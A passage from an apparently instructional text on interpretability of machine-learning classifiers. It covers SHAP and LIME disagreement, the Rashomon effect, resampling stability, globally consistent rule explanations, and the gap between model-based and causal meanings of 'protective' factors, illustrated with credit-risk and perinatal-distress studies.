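Whether it is a mistake to give a suppressor importance depends on the question. Someone looking for signs of an illness should ignore the clothes, but someone checking the model needs to know about them, since a wrong entry in that column would produce a wrong prediction. A score based on covariance can also make the reverse error of giving importance to a feature that the classifier ignores. It would do so for coffee, which has a positive covariance with the predictions over the whole running example.

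For single items, pattern mining behaves like the covariance score, so it would find nothing unusual about people in light clothes. But it could find the combination of a high scale reading and light clothes, which goes with a high body weight, and querying the model would then confirm that it uses both.

### Explanations that disagree

Two explanation methods can describe the same prediction differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict psychological distress in Aboriginal mothers during pregnancy and after birth, then used SHAP and LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for two women. The methods mostly agreed, but only LIME listed not needing help with housing among the main protective factors. For the second woman, only SHAP counted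 trouble sleeping as a risk factor.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may measure different quantities. The values of +0.06 and 0 for coffee are both correct under their own definitions. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed about $x_3$ because both use a linear approximation, so their agreement does not prove that both are right. When two methods disagree about an item, changing that item and querying the model again at least shows whether the prediction depends on it with everything else held fixed.

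Equally accurate models can also have different explanations, a problem known as the Rashomon effect. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) trained eight kinds of model on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Their average accuracy ranged only from 70.7% to 72.6%, but the models differed in which applicants they classified as likely to default. Explaining why one model refused a loan therefore doesn't explain why the applicant is a bad risk, because an equally accurate model might have approved it.

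Tests of *CFIRE* on 50 networks per dataset show that the method works for many accurate models. The explanations of those models are still not interchangeable, because a method that gave two different models the same rules would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Resampling and changed thresholds

A pattern may also depend on which people happen to be in the dataset. One can test this by resampling: draw 1,000 records at random, putting each one back before the next draw, mine the new dataset, and repeat. In the running example, {S, H, E} has 40 records on average in these samples, but the number typically varies by about 6. A small change in the minimum support then makes a large difference to how often the search finds the pattern:

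| Minimum support | Share of resampled datasets in which {S, H, E} survives |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 96% |
| 4% | just over half |
| 5% | about 7% |

Coffee does much better in this test. With 272 records and an odds ratio of 2.33, it would be a risk pattern in almost every resampled dataset. Yet the classifier uses the unstable pattern and not coffee. Resampling shows whether an association would reappear among similar people, so it checks the first step of the argument but not the second.

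Changing the threshold for the label can also change an explanation. If a clinic lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4, all 120 smokers with high blood pressure would be labeled high-risk. The confidence of {S, H} would rise from 0.67 to 1.0, and exercise would no longer affect anyone's label, even though the model's probabilities would not change. Explanations of probabilities avoid this problem. For explanations of labels, an analyst can report which patterns still hold at a slightly different threshold.

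### Rules that hold for everyone who matches

Some unstable or misleading explanations are easy to contradict. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant credit, giving "credit history of less than 10 years" as the reason, and the applicant then meets someone with a shorter history who got a loan. Rudin and Shaposhnik's consistent rules prevent this, at least for past cases, because the model must have given every record that matches a rule the same label. The rule must also match the applicant and have a simple form, such as a few conditions joined by "and".

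To find such a rule, the method chooses conditions that the person meets until no one with the opposite label meets them all. For a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise, the rule has to exclude the 920 people who are not high-risk. "Smoker" excludes 700 of them, "high blood pressure" another 180, and "does not exercise" the last 40. Finding the shortest rule is a minimum set cover problem, which is hard in theory but often manageable in practice.

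Requiring consistency makes a rule either longer or applicable to fewer people. Chen, Lin and colleagues measured this on the FICO data in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). For each applicant, they first looked for the shortest consistent rule, then for the one that covered the most people with the same number of conditions or slightly more.

| Search | Average number of conditions | Rules that cover fewer than 10 people |
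|---|---|---|
| Shortest rule | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Widest coverage, same length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Widest coverage, one more condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Widest coverage, two more conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

A rule that covers very few people is weak support for a decision, because it may be consistent only by luck. Chen and colleagues' tool first looks for a rule covering more than ten people and, if it finds none, lowers the requirement to five. If that also fails, it treats the applicant as an outlier and gives no rule, so people with unusual records may get no explanation.

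Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, relax the requirement instead. They look for the widest-coverage rule that holds for at least a fraction $q$ of the people who match it, for example 85%. In the running example, setting $q$ to 0.65 would allow the rule "smokers with high blood pressure are high-risk" and raise coverage from 80 people to 120, but the rule would leave out exercise, the item that makes the difference. The search is also slow. In their tests, even for fully consistent rules, a standard solver took 101 seconds on average to find the widest one among 1,000 records and 1,852 seconds among 10,000. The relaxed problem is harder still, so Peng and colleagues solve smaller versions of it with only some of the conditions.

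Perfect consistency doesn't show that the model uses the items in the rule. "Smokers who take tablets and do not exercise are high-risk" holds for all 80 people it covers, but the model may not use all three items. Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because a rule about credit history would be true whether or not the model used credit history. Their example from criminal justice is race, which correlates with age and criminal history, so a rule that mentions race could summarise the predictions of a model that has no race column. They argue that the news organisation ProPublica mistook such a summary for a description of how the model works when it accused the COMPAS score of bias. Whether a score uses race is a separate question from whether unequal error rates between groups are fair.

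A rule that is consistent with the dataset can also fail for people outside it. Geng and colleagues checked rules against other possible combinations of feature values. On the Adult income data, 97.4% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method failed for at least one combination, as did about 87% of the rules from Anchors. However, a single counterexample counts as a failure, and it may be a combination that no real person has.

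Their own method looks for counterexamples while it builds the rule. For a smoker with high blood pressure who does not exercise, it might proceed as follows:

1. Start with "smokers are high-risk" and search for a smoker with the other label. Suppose it finds one with high blood pressure who exercises.
2. Add the feature that differs, which gives "smokers who do not exercise are high-risk".
3. Search again. A smoker with normal blood pressure who does not exercise is not high-risk, so add high blood pressure.
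4. Stop when the search finds no more counterexamples.

In tests where the classifier was a rule with six conditions, two versions of this method always recovered the rule exactly. Only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method were even consistent. But on a neural network trained on the FICO data, 9% of the rules from one version and 1% from the other were inconsistent, because the search had missed a counterexample.

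Mencía and colleagues work out which rules no future record could contradict. A rule qualifies if the dataset already contains every possible combination of values that matches it, all with the same label. In the original running example, "people who exercise are not high-risk" qualifies. It leaves smoking and blood pressure open, and all four combinations of these occur among people who exercise. But if the dataset also has a column for tablets, which the classifier ignores, there are eight combinations, and only four occur. For a smoker with high blood pressure, the shortest guaranteed rule then grows from one item to three and becomes "people who exercise, have high blood pressure and take tablets are not high-risk".

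On real data, the guarantee usually requires too many conditions. In a dataset of 59 animals with 16 features, the shortest guaranteed rule had 14 conditions. In a dataset of 3,196 chess positions with 36 features, it had 31. Rules were short only in a dataset of cars that contained all 1,728 possible combinations of feature values, where the shortest rule for each car used an average of 2.1 of the 6 features.

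### Three meanings of "protective"

Even when the model uses a pattern, the word "protective" is ambiguous. It can mean that the pattern lowers this model's output, that people with the pattern have better outcomes, or that adopting it would improve a person's outcome. Queries to the model can establish the first claim, and outcome records can establish the second. The third requires an experiment, or a study that accounts for other differences between people with and without the pattern.

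The meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the tablets. In the classifier that uses tablets in place of blood pressure, taking them raises the predicted risk. If people fall ill as often as the classifier predicts, those who take tablets also fall ill more often than those who don't, because they have high blood pressure. Tablets are therefore a risk factor by the first two meanings. Yet doctors prescribe them because they lower blood pressure, and a patient who stopped taking them to lower the predicted risk could come to harm.

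The same caution applies to the Covid-19 patient whose hypertension had a SHAP value in favour of survival. That value describes a random forest's output and is no reason to think that hypertension protects anyone. Xu and colleagues stress that their explanations are not causal claims about the process that produced the data.

In the perinatal study by Wang and colleagues, the wording shifts easily between these meanings. They used data on 293 mothers at six health services in Western Australia, with 20 questions as predictors and a five-question distress scale as the outcome. An explainable boosting machine performed best, with an accuracy of 85%. For a woman the model placed at low risk, they call hardly ever feeling lonely and hardly ever blaming herself "strongly protective factors". They list "often" making her family proud as a risk factor, because only the top answer, "almost always",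 strongly lowered the prediction. That label makes sense only as a statement about the model's output, not as advice or as a judgement of the woman's life.

Elsewhere, they describe positive family relationships as "a key protective factor in mitigating poor perinatal mental health". A reader could take this to mean that better relationships would reduce distress. Earlier studies they cite support the association, but their own data cannot establish the effect. The answers about loneliness and family come from the same dataset as the distress scores, and a woman's distress can cause loneliness as well as result from it.

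The study's claims are more modest than some of its wording. Wang and colleagues want to correct screening's tendency to focus on risk scores and overlook mothers' strengths and circumstances, and they chose the questions with Aboriginal researchers and health workers. They conclude that such models have the potential to predict distress and may help health professionals interpret an assessment. They note that the sample was small and not random, and that the model still needs to be tested on data from other regions and clinically validated.
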